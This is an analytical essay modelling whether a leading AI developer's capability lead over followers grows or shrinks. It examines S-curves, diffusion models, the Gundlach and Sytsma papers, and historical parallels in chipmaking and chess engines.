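The simple S-curve equation, exponential growth with a brake, leaves out the part of the story that worries Bostrom. Its percentage growth rate falls from the very beginning, so a follower with a fixed lag is always closing the ratio, if imperceptibly at first. To include an intelligence explosion, the growth rate has to climb before it falls. One way to get this is to let the *logarithm* of capability follow the S-curve:

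$$x(t) = \log_{10}A(t) = \frac{12}{1+e^{-2t}}$$

The leader starts near zero, passes 6 orders of magnitude at $t=0$ and levels off at 12. The 2 sets the steepness per year. At the midpoint, the leader improves at a rate of 6 orders of magnitude (a millionfold) a year, compared with roughly tenfold a year today. The curve is an illustration, not a forecast, although 12 orders of magnitude is close to some estimates of how much today's systems could improve.

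We can place a follower on the same curve, six months behind the leader. That lag is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a delay of six to seven months for open-weight models in cyber capabilities.

| Years after the leader's midpoint | Leader (orders of magnitude) | Follower (orders of magnitude) | Leader's level relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 7 times |
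| 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 590 times |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 870 times |
| 1 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 63 times |
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 7 times |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 2.3 times |
| 2.5 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 1.4 times |

The gap peaks at about 2.9 orders of magnitude, or 870-fold. It stays above tenfold for about 2.3 years and falls below twofold about 1.8 years after the peak. Followers eventually catch up, as the catch-up argument predicts, but the leader first gains the large lead that Bostrom expects.

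The ratio peaks and starts to fall while the leader still has 4.5 orders of magnitude to climb, a factor of more than 30,000. A follower could therefore be closing the relative gap while the leader's systems were still improving faster than any technology in history. The absolute difference keeps growing for about another 1.7 years, until the ratio has fallen to about 2.5.

For a curve of this shape with ceiling $K$ and steepness $k$, the peak gap in orders of magnitude is

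$$K\tanh\!\left(\frac{kL}{4}\right)$$

where tanh is a function that is nearly equal to its input when the input is small. For short lags, the peak is therefore roughly proportional to the ceiling, the steepness and the lag. Because the result is in orders of magnitude, modest changes in the inputs make a large difference to the ratio. Halving either the steepness or the lag cuts the peak from 870-fold to about 31-fold. With a four-month lag, it is about 96-fold. Anyone who uses a curve like this to argue that the leader would or wouldn't be dominant is mostly arguing about the steepness.

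If the decisive threshold is at 4 orders of magnitude, the leader is about 140-fold ahead when it crosses. When the follower crosses six months later, the leader is near 6.9 orders of magnitude, about 800-fold ahead. The leader's advantage grows throughout the six months when only it has the decisive capability.

With the threshold at 11, the leader is about 24-fold ahead when it crosses, but only about fourfold ahead, near 11.6, when the follower gets there. The leader still has six months alone above the threshold, as before, but the ceiling reduces how much capability it can add in that time. A high threshold might save the follower if the leader also needs an overwhelming margin to disable it, but not if crossing the threshold is enough to do so within weeks.

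### A follower that climbs more slowly

A fixed lag assumes that the follower improves as quickly as the leader did at the same level, which favors a follower with fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Smaller companies have strong reasons to find efficient methods, but if everyone can use those methods, a tenfold gap in effective compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI also expects leading companies to gain more from using their best AI for their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing stayed the same.

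Suppose the follower in the S-curve example reaches the first order of magnitude six months after the leader, then moves along the curve at 80% of the leader's pace. The lag grows to 13 months by the time the follower reaches 11 orders of magnitude. The peak ratio between leader and follower rises from 870-fold to about 15,000-fold, and the ratio takes about 11 months longer to fall below two. This weakens the argument that followers catch up, although the gap still closes eventually because both face the same ceiling.

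Fishing-out alone helps a follower much less. On the time-squared path, a follower that always moves at 80% of the leader's pace tends towards $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the leader's level, which leaves the leader about 1.6 times as capable. To catch up, a slower follower needs either an actual ceiling or help from the leader.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Economists had a model of such help long before anyone applied it to AI. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, asked how quickly producers such as farmers take up the best techniques already known. They began with a fixed lag and found it unsatisfactory, since people should adopt faster when there is more to gain. In their improved model, the speed of adoption is proportional to the distance still to go. With the leader at $A$ and the follower at $F$,

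$$\dot{F} = \phi\,(A - F)$$

The constant $\phi$ measures how well the follower learns. If the leader grows steadily at rate $g$, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's settles at $1 + g/\phi$. If the leader stops growing, the ratio falls to 1, as the catch-up argument requires.

Take a follower that learns quickly enough to close 90% of the gap in a year if the leader stands still:

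| Leader's growth per year | Ratio it settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 4.0 | 2.4 months |
| Tenfold | 2.0 | 3.6 months |
| Doubling | 1.3 | 4.6 months |
| 10% | 1.04 | 5.1 months |

When the leader is fast, the follower's learning holds the ratio down. With a fixed lag of 3.6 months, a jump from tenfold to thousandfold growth would raise the ratio from 2 to 8, but with learning it rises only to 4. As the leader slows down, however, the lag gets longer, as the last column shows. The follower was moving quickly because it had so much to learn, and it has less to learn from a slowing leader.

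*Agreements Have a Clock* reaches a similar result for a leader that stops completely while the follower also does its own research. The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because its own slower research has to close the last part of the gap. The paper takes both durations as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It calculates that for both to hold, copying would have to supply about 81% of the follower's progress at the start, a share nobody has measured directly.

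The same distinction matters when progress speeds up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Daniel Kokotajlo withdraws a central part of the argument that one project could keep a decisive lead through a gradual transition. Kokotajlo had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project is hoarding 100 ideas and its rivals find 100 a year, it is a year ahead. If they speed up to 1,000 a year, the same hoard puts it about five weeks ahead.

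Kokotajlo adapts Bostrom's cyclist analogy to two identical cars accelerating down a slip road, three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind behind both cars, which represents discoveries open to everyone, the distance between them grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

This correction is good, but it applies to a world where progress is speeding up. Near a ceiling, the effect reverses. If rivals' progress falls to ten ideas a year, the hoard of 100 ideas would take them ten years to match. A commenter also asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and conceded that the model had assumed that the necessary time shrinks as progress speeds up. This matters because shared progress can shorten a leader's head start without taking away any of its secrets.

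Followers today can learn a lot from the leader. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which worked through problems step by step before answering, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI's rough guess is that training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but doesn't eliminate it. A leader could also keep its best model to itself, leaving followers no outputs to train on.

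It's harder to show that followers close the gaps by learning from the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' successive models across different capabilities and finds that they improve most where they lag. But a stronger rival does not predict a stronger next model once the study accounts for how good the developer's previous model was. The estimated effect is −0.078 with a standard error of 0.116, so it could easily be zero.

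This pattern fits diminishing returns better than it fits the Nelson and Phelps model, in which a stronger leader makes the follower improve faster. According to the study, its data can't identify the cause. Noise would produce some of the same pattern, because a model that scores low by chance will tend to have a successor that scores higher.

Learning supports the catch-up argument by keeping the ratio small, and it helps most while the leader is moving fast. But it won't reliably shorten the lag as the leader slows.

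### New curves and unequal ceilings

Convergence on the first curve may be temporary, because a leader that is levelling off has a strong reason to look for a different approach. Suppose it finds one worth another 12 orders of magnitude, with the midpoint of the new S-curve five years after that of the old one. If a follower is six months behind on both curves, the leader's advantage falls to about 1.5-fold between the two curves, then climbs back to 870-fold. If the follower takes a year to switch, the second peak is above 300,000-fold.

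AI has already had a milder version of such a jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. This shows that a new method can raise the growth rate of the whole frontier, although progress hadn't plateaued beforehand, so the leader wasn't escaping a ceiling. If followers stay a fixed time behind, faster growth widens the capability gap. How often leaders made such jumps in older technologies is a question for the historical record, but a self-improving leader would at least have the most capable AI researchers looking for the next method.

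The last assumption to relax is that both projects have the same ceiling. A lower ceiling for the follower alone helps the leader. If the follower's ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude and the leader's is still 12, the ratio between the projects settles at tenfold. Once the leader passes 11, the lag is infinite, because the follower will never reach the leader's level.

Rasmus Andersen raises this objection to the economic version of the model in *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, the blog post that accompanies Latham-Proença's note. He points out that many poorer countries never completed earlier technological transitions. The spread of electricity and the effective use of computers is still incomplete across much of the world. Latham-Proença agrees that a fixed lag is probably too optimistic, but says that a lower endpoint for the followers would only widen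 the gap.

Unequal ceilings can also favour the follower. If the follower's approach has a ceiling of 13 orders of magnitude and the leader's has a ceiling of 12, a follower that starts six months behind passes the leader when both are at about 11.4. The leader then stays behind unless it changes its approach, and its early start doesn't help it make that change.

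## What do models of leading and trailing AI developers show?

Two formal models of AI competition give opposite results on whether leads shrink. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues find that developers on small, fixed budgets end up close to the best-funded ones. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma finds that most leads grow, often until the leader's income is a hundred times the follower's. Both models are simple enough to check by hand, and their results depend heavily on what the modellers chose to measure and hold constant.

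### A follower on a fixed budget

Gundlach and colleagues measure capability by *loss*, which is how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. They start from a published formula for the lowest loss a developer can reach with training compute $C$, counted in arithmetic operations:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

The 1.7 is the loss from unpredictability in the text itself, which no amount of training removes. The first term is the excess loss, which falls with more compute. Halving it takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

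The follower in this model spends $1,000 on training, year after year. Its effective compute grows anyway, because a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.9-fold a year. The leader gets both gains and also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with the same compute $C_0$, the difference in loss after $t$ years is

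$$\Delta L = A\left[(g_a g_h)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha}$$

where $A$ is 1070, $\alpha$ is 0.155, and $g_h$, $g_a$ and $g_i$ are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster, so the gap opens and later closes. It peaks at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_h g_a g_i)}{\ln(g_h g_a)}\right)$$

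which is about 3.3 years with these numbers. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, gives about nine. The clock starts at the time when the follower's budget was enough to train the best model in the world. For $1,000, that was 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that OpenAI's GPT-2 cost in 2019, the leader's advantage should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s.

The same formula gives other measures of the lead. The lag below is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current loss.

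| Years | Leader's spending relative to follower's | Difference in loss | Follower's excess loss relative to leader's | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 1.2 times | 0.9 years |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 | 1.9 times | 3.1 years |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 7.2 times | 9.3 years |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 52 times | 19 years |

The difference in loss between the leader and the follower shrinks, but the ratio of their excess losses keeps growing, and the follower falls almost a year further behind every year. This is worse for the follower than a fixed lag, under which a slowing leader doesn't get further ahead in time.

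The scenario in the last row couldn't happen, since the leader's training would cost about $110 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. But Gundlach and colleagues also tried versions in which investment growth slows or stops after five years, and the difference in loss hardly changed. The table also supports their basic point about diminishing returns, because in year ten the leader spends 340,000 times as much for a sevenfold reduction in excess loss.

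They also argue that the models become hard to tell apart, because an ideal judge who accepts a 5% chance of error needs more and more text to work out which model predicts better. But by their formula, the judge needs about 13 tokens (words or fragments of words) when the gap peaks and about 220 in year 20, which is still only a long paragraph. A human reader would need more.

### Cheap models and top models

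The paper's data are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best model that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the two had converged remarkably by 2025. When they instead grouped models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed steady or growing. The gap they observed was largest in 2023 and 2024, which didn't fit the path their training model predicted. A research brief on the paper, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), calls the price data suggestive but sparse.

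Prices have kept falling since then. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, reports each model's average cost per task on its Intelligence Index. In its July figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 60 at $2.75 a task, about 13 times the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 51 at $0.21. The cheapest model to score 59 was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at $1.04. By early September, Artificial Analysis listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at that level for $0.55, so the price had nearly halved in seven weeks. The top score was 61 in early August, one point higher than in July, according to Artificial Analysis's *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

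These comparisons cover the price of using a model, but a self-improving leader's rivals would need to build one. OpenAI sells both Luna and Sol, so the gap between them is not a gap between developers, and Meta does not have a small budget. Gundlach and colleagues explain why convergence is so much faster for users. If running costs fall tenfold, the same money runs a model ten times as large, which corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute. Users keep gaining until they can afford the best model on the market. But someone must first train that model and offer it for sale, and a leader aiming for dominance might not sell it.

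### If the leader keeps its methods secret

In the model, the follower gets every improvement in algorithms at the same moment as the leader. A leader whose AI systems do the research could keep many of them to itself. Lowering the follower's growth rate in the same formula, and leaving the leader's alone, shows how much this matters:

| Follower's yearly gain from algorithms | Years until the gap peaks | Difference in loss at the peak | Difference in loss after ten years |
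|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold, the same as the leader's | 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 1.7-fold, half as many doublings | 4.1 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| None | 5.8 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

With no gain from algorithms, the follower still benefits from cheaper hardware, so the gap eventually closes, but it takes about 43 years to fall to 0.09. Fogelson and colleagues, who extended the original model, reply that the gap still closes in the long run as long as some progress reaches everyone. They're right, but a delay of decades makes the result irrelevant to a contest over self-improving AI.

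*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives some evidence on how much developers already keep secret. It splits improvements in language models into scale, shared progress and each developer's private techniques. These techniques contribute less to advancing the frontier than to building efficient smaller models. Below the frontier, they matter as much as shared progress does. This makes the middle row of the table a more reasonable guess than the first for a follower that has to rely on shared progress, although followers can also develop private techniques.

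The 2.8 figure is doubtful for a small developer. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which treats better algorithms as a multiplier that is the same at every scale. The paper tested for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later found the opposite. Part of the trouble is how researchers measure this progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the usual method, counting whatever improvement extra computing power doesn't explain, assumes that hardware and algorithms contribute separately.

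If the best methods work mainly at large scale, a follower with few chips has trouble recognising them, because they look unimpressive in small experiments. Fogelson and colleagues treat this as if the leader were raising its spending faster, which doesn't change the long-run result. Their approach addresses the mathematics of convergence, but the follower would still have to find the methods.

### Convergence by construction

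In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the leader only outspends the follower. If self-improvement instead raised the leader's effective compute a thousandfold a year, while the follower's kept growing 3.9-fold a year, the difference in loss between them would peak at 0.46 after about two years and fall to 0.10 by year ten. That is close to the 0.09 for a leader that only spends more, even though the self-improving leader would have more than a billion billion times as much effective compute.

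A leader's excess loss cannot fall below zero. Once it is close to zero, the difference between the follower's excess loss and the leader's depends almost entirely on how fast the follower improves, so an intelligence explosion barely changes it. An explosion would greatly increase the ratio of the two, however, to about 5,400 to 1 by year ten instead of 7 to 1.

The same thing happens on any score with a maximum. For a score without a maximum, Fogelson and colleagues prove, assuming a reasonably smooth curve, that two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates end up with equal scores only if the score rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising by only 0.69 when compute goes from $10^{20}$ to $10^{40}$ operations.

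Many scores that have a maximum are closely related to scores that don't. When a model makes few mistakes, its error rate on a fixed task is roughly proportional to its excess loss. The follower with the $1,000 budget would therefore make about seven times as many mistakes as the leader in year ten and 52 times as many in year 20, even as their percentage scores converged. If a long task consists of independent steps that all have to succeed, the leader could also complete tasks about seven times as long as the follower could in year ten and 52 times as long in year 20, with the same chance of success.

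METR uses a measure of this kind, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Fogelson and colleagues use it in a stylised projection where a leader and a follower start level at GPT-4's release in March 2023. Under their constants, after five years the leader handles tasks about 15 times as long as the follower can, and its success rate on one-hour tasks is 26 percentage points higher. After ten years, the leader handles tasks more than 200 times as long, but its advantage on one-hour tasks has shrunk to under three points.

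Both comparisons are correct. The follower would have caught up for someone who needs an hour of programming done at a time, but not for someone who wants an AI to run a research project for a year. The second kind of work seems to matter much more for a self-improving leader, because research on the next system takes a long time and mistakes in it accumulate.

The choice of measure matters even more when the two developers' systems compete directly. A chess program on a cheap phone can beat a world champion, so it wins about as often against people as the strongest program does, but it loses to that program. A standard model of such contests gives each player a strength and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the two players' combined strength. A player with 99 times its opponent's strength therefore wins 99% of the time. Researchers have found that strength rises as a power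 of training compute in several board games. If that continued, a leader whose compute kept growing faster than its rival's would win nearly every game between them, even though both beat every human.

Gundlach and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover contests between adversaries, because an adversary looks for situations its rival handles badly, and small differences in performance can have a large effect on who wins. They still expect diminishing returns to reappear as players approach perfect play. They are also unsure whether the argument applies to AI that trains on data it has generated or selected, since it might learn skills that don't appear in human text. A self-improving leader trying to overpower its rivals would fall under both exceptions, so the paper is weak evidence about that case.

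A leader's advantage may stop growing even when it is measured on a scale with no maximum. METR's measure of task length has no upper limit, but Fogelson and colleagues note that using more computing power on a task has so far brought sharply diminishing gains. In some board games, playing strength also levels off as programs run for longer. Whether a leader's advantage keeps growing therefore depends partly on the task, and choosing better units won't settle the question.

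Two models with similar scores near a test's maximum can also differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one model answers 98% of the questions correctly and another answers 96%. If a job needs ten correct answers in a row, and mistakes are independent, the first model finishes it 82% of the time and the second only 66%. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, too, the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task needs several correct answers.

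Diminishing returns can also be limited to one method of improving AI. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at a test in which AI writes computer programs. Raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the pass rate from about 65% to 75%, and the same trend implied that a trillion dollars would raise it only to 90%. But record scores were already above the trend, because people had found better ways to use existing models. A follower relying on that trend would have underestimated the leader's progress.

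### A lead that feeds on itself

Sytsma's RAND model tracks the gaps between two economic blocs directly. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0.69 means that the leader is twice as far along and 4.6 means a hundred times. The technology gap $\Delta x$ changes according to

$$\dot{\Delta x} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\overline{\Delta z}$$

Here $\phi$ is a head start that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The last term represents learning from use, where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is how much more widely the leader deploys AI, within the limits of its hardware, and $\beta$ is how much that experience improves its technology.

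The middle term is the self-feedback, and most of the results depend on $\lambda_x$. If $\lambda_x$ is negative, technology spreads and the gap shrinks. At −0.14, the logarithm of the ratio halves in about five years. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead. At 0.1, with no other effects, a twofold lead becomes fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold after 14.

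Two more equations cover deployment and hardware. Better technology encourages wider deployment, a shortage of hardware holds deployment back, and higher income pays for more hardware. Sytsma illustrates the model with several cases, all of which begin with the same six-month head start:

| Case | Self-feedback in technology ($\lambda_x$) | Learning from deployment ($\beta$) | Outcome over 20 years |
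|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | Rapid return to parity |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | Lasting but limited gap |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | Runaway gap |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.1 | 0.1 | Runaway gap |

In the scaling wall scenario, the follower catches up as the catch-up argument predicts: technology stops accelerating its own growth, the follower absorbs what the leader knows, and the lead disappears. But this scenario also differs from the intelligence explosion in its assumptions about hardware and AI productivity. In the scaling wall, hardware severely limits deployment, and a unit of AI labour is no more productive than a unit of human labour. In the intelligence explosion, the hardware limit is mild and AI labour is ten times as productive as human labour. The return to parity therefore can't be attributed to $\lambda_x$ alone.

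Diminishing returns to research don't help the follower much if the leader still gets large returns from deployment. In the flywheel case, the technology gap would fade by itself almost as quickly as in the wall case, but the leader learns so much from deployment, and deploys so much more as a result, that the gap keeps growing. When hardware is plentiful, this happens whenever $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$, where $\rho$ is how strongly better technology increases deployment and $\lambda_z$ is the self-feedback in deployment.

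### Why most of the simulated leads grow

Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times with settings drawn at random from wide ranges. About 20% of the runs converged. Roughly 40% to 60% reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responded. Positive self-feedback was present in 96% of those runs, and they took about ten years on average to reach the gap. Some took only three, according to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The few that reached the gap without positive self-feedback took a median of 14.5 years, and nearly all did so because the leader kept turning its extra income into hardware.

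These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for $\lambda_x$. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, which made self-feedback positive in about five eighths of the runs. Positive self-feedback always produces divergence in this model, so at most about three eighths of the runs could have converged, regardless of deployment or hardware.

More than half of the runs with a fading technology gap converged. Only about 5% of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with nearly 80% of the runs with positive self-feedback. If the range had stopped at +0.10, about 42% of runs would have converged, twice the actual share, with no change to the model.

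The upper limit of +0.50 is weakly supported. Sytsma assumes a fourfold acceleration, drawing on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the result would be 0.21.

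Another problem is that 0.53 is how much faster the leader's technology would grow than the follower's, whereas $\lambda_x$ is that difference *per unit of gap*. The two are equal only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. A constant difference in growth rates would still widen the gap exponentially, but with $\lambda_x$ the difference itself increases as the gap widens.

### No run meets a wall after an explosion

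A more basic limitation for the catch-up argument is that every run keeps its settings for all 20 years. No run therefore covers the disputed case, in which a leader with positive self-feedback first has an explosion and then hits a wall.

Without a wall, the model produces absurdly large numbers. At $\lambda_x = 0.5$, a twofold lead in technology would grow in 20 years to a ratio with more than 6,000 digits. Sytsma's results don't depend on such values, because he counts a run as decisive once the income gap passes a hundredfold. He acknowledges that constant settings are a simplification. He notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, a runaway lead could instead settle at a very large but finite gap.

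It's easy to see roughly what a change of regime would do. Take a leader that starts with a twofold lead, ignore deployment, and let income follow technology one for one. Give the leader positive self-feedback for ten years, then switch to the scaling wall's −0.25:

| Self-feedback in the first ten years | Lead when the wall arrives | Time from then until the lead is back to twofold |
|---|---|---|
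| +0.1 | 6.6 times | 4 years |
| +0.2 | 168 times | 8 years |

The leader in the second row reaches a hundredfold lead after about nine and a half years. By the RAND study's definition, it would then have a decisive advantage, but the follower would be back within a factor of two less than a decade later. The leader in the first row never gets close to a hundredfold lead. Because the calculation assumes a ceiling that eventually erases any lead, it can only show how large the lead becomes first.

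A scaling wall would help a follower far more than the policies Sytsma tested for countering a growing lead, though the follower can't decide when a wall arrives. In the tests, the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest package, which combines tight chip restrictions with measures to slow the leader's research, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the affected runs without positive self-feedback, but in only 12% of those with it. This is partly because the package lowers $\lambda_x$ by just 0.06. Going from the explosion case to the scaling wall lowers it by 0.35, nearly six times as much.

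Sytsma's model may also make the recovery look too reliable. Its equations are close to linear, so the size of a gap affects how long it takes to close but not whether it closes. In the model, a leader with 168 times its rival's income loses its lead just as surely as one with twice as much. The model covers income but leaves out military power, alliances and third countries. A real leader with that much more money could buy up the chips its rival needs or use force to stop the rival from running them, and the model includes neither possibility.

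## Did past technologies converge as they neared a limit?

In Sytsma's model, no leader reaches a limit after a period of rapid growth, but several older technologies went through something similar. Unlike a self-improving AI, they relied on people for all their research. We can still use their records to see whether rivals converged once the leader slowed down, and how long that took.

### Do technologies follow S-curves?

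Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the S-curve among managers in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort spent on improving it, rather than time. One of his cases was tyre cord, where nylon replaced rayon and polyester then replaced nylon. Leading firms kept spending on the old material after its performance had levelled off, while an attacker started on one with more room to improve. In a 2008 interview with Consulting Magazine, *guru built for destruction*, Foster repeated that leadership changes hands when one technology replaces another.

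Foster's attackers win by moving to another curve, whereas in the catch-up argument, followers climb the leader's curve while the leader is stuck at the top.

Clayton Christensen tested the idea on disk drives in two papers published in 1992. In the first, he found that components, such as the heads that read and write data, improved along S-curves, but firms levelled off at very different points. Some got far more performance out of an old component than their rivals had before abandoning it. Christensen suggested that progress sometimes stopped because a firm expected a technology to mature and stopped investing in it. The firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old component.

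The second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), found that new firms had an advantage in new architectures, meaning new ways of combining components, but not in the components themselves. The main architectural change was to smaller drives. Christensen later reported in *The Innovator's Dilemma* that two thirds of the companies making 14-inch drives never brought out an 8-inch model, and the rest were about two years late.

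Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis ran a broader test in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), tracing the performance of 14 technologies in four markets, including computer monitors and printers. Their results contradicted the single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. The paths of competing technologies crossed more than once in some cases and never in others. In a summary of later work, they give the example of gas-discharge lighting, which stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, then regained its lead after almost 20 years.

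A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a leader has reached its ceiling, and a follower that catches up during one may fall behind again at the next jump.

### Chip manufacturing

Intel was the clear leader in making processors in 2012, when it began selling chips with three-dimensional transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, took about three more years to do the same. Intel planned to release the chips two generations later, which it called 10-nanometre, in 2016, but didn't ship them in volume until 2019. TSMC had started volume production of a roughly equivalent process in 2018, so Intel's three-year lead had disappeared in about six years.

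The approaching limit was part of the reason Intel fell behind. The features on a chip had become much smaller than the wavelength of the light that printed them, so manufacturers had to print a single layer in several passes and align them almost perfectly. Intel tried to increase density 2.7-fold in one generation this way, when a doubling was normal. TSMC took smaller steps with the same kind of light and practised on a huge volume of phone chips. The difficulty of the work made mistakes more damaging, but Intel's misjudgement also contributed. If the limit alone had been responsible, TSMC would have slowed down at the same point and the two would have ended up level, but TSMC overtook Intel.

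Intel has been the follower for years. It signed the first outside customer for its 18A process in November 2026, five years into its effort to take on TSMC (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Intel forecasts that its next process, 14A, will perform within 5% of TSMC's A14 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*). It plans to begin volume production of 14A in 2028, so even if its forecast is right, returning to near parity will have taken a decade.

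Chinese chipmakers are further behind, and some analysts expect a slower Moore's law to help them because the leaders are advancing more slowly. A slowdown does shrink the level gap for a follower a fixed number of years behind. By TSMC's figures, the density of its logic circuits rose about 3.3-fold between the processes it introduced in 2015 and 2018, but a little less than twofold between those of 2020 and late 2025. A follower five years behind would have had about a seventh of TSMC's density at the first pace, but would have more than half at the second.

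The lag between TSMC and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has not shrunk. SMIC reached both the 28-nanometre generation and the next major one about four years after TSMC. Its first 7-nanometre phone chip appeared in 2023, five years after TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres. Export controls make this hard to interpret, because they prevent SMIC from buying the machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Without the controls, the lag might have shrunk.

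The controls are also relevant to whether a leader can use its lead before it fades. Intel earned enormous profits from its lead but could not stop TSMC from building factories. The United States and its allies have some ability to slow SMIC, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines. That power comes from controlling something the follower needs, and it can outlast a lead in chips.

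Most chipmakers that trailed the leader never caught up, because they stopped trying to make leading-edge chips. More than 20 companies could make them in the early 2000s, and now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel are still trying.

### Chess engines

Chess has a definite ceiling, since nobody can beat a perfect player from a theoretically drawn position. Most experts believe the starting position is a theoretical draw. The best chess programs are now so strong that they usually draw with each other from ordinary openings.

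Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. In November 2025, the testing site SCCT (2025) ran ten of the top engines against each other. At 15 minutes a side plus three seconds a move, 93% of games were draws. Stockfish ranked first, 9 Elo points ahead of Reckless in second and 44 ahead of the engine in tenth. A 9-point lead means an expected score of 51%.

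In faster games, with two minutes a side plus one second a move, the draw rate was 87% and the gaps were 17 and 76 points. More thinking time brings every engine closer to perfect play, and it roughly halved the gaps. The engines were the same in both tests, so copying can't explain the smaller gaps. This makes the result unusually clean evidence that a ceiling can cause convergence.

Copying helps explain how so many engines got so close to the top. Stockfish's developers publish its code, and they trained the neural network in Stockfish 18 on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by a competing engine, Leela Chess Zero. In a September 2026 rating list for Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions, Reckless was 8 points ahead of Stockfish 18, which was about the margin of error (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*).

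The convergence depends heavily on the starting position. Pohl's *UHO 2022 Openings released* (2022) tested Stockfish against KomodoDragon, another leading engine, using four sets of ordinary openings and several sets that give White an advantage. When each engine plays White once from the same unbalanced opening, neither benefits overall from the advantage.

| Openings | Games | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Elo gap |
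|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,000 | 8.5% | 90.4% | 1.1% | 26 |
| White clearly better | 1,000 | 34.0% | 57.5% | 8.5% | 91 |
| White much better | 1,000 | 45.6% | 27.1% | 27.3% | 65 |

The engines were the same in each row, but the measured gap more than tripled when White began with a clear advantage. These positions are close to the border between a win and a draw, where a slight inaccuracy can change the result. If White's advantage is too large, White tends to win whichever engine plays White, and the gap shrinks again.

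Small differences mattered even in the ordinary openings. Stockfish won 340 of the 383 games that weren't drawn. If the odds were the same in every game and the games were independent, a follower in its opponent's position could draw nine games in ten and still lose a 100-game match about 99% of the time.

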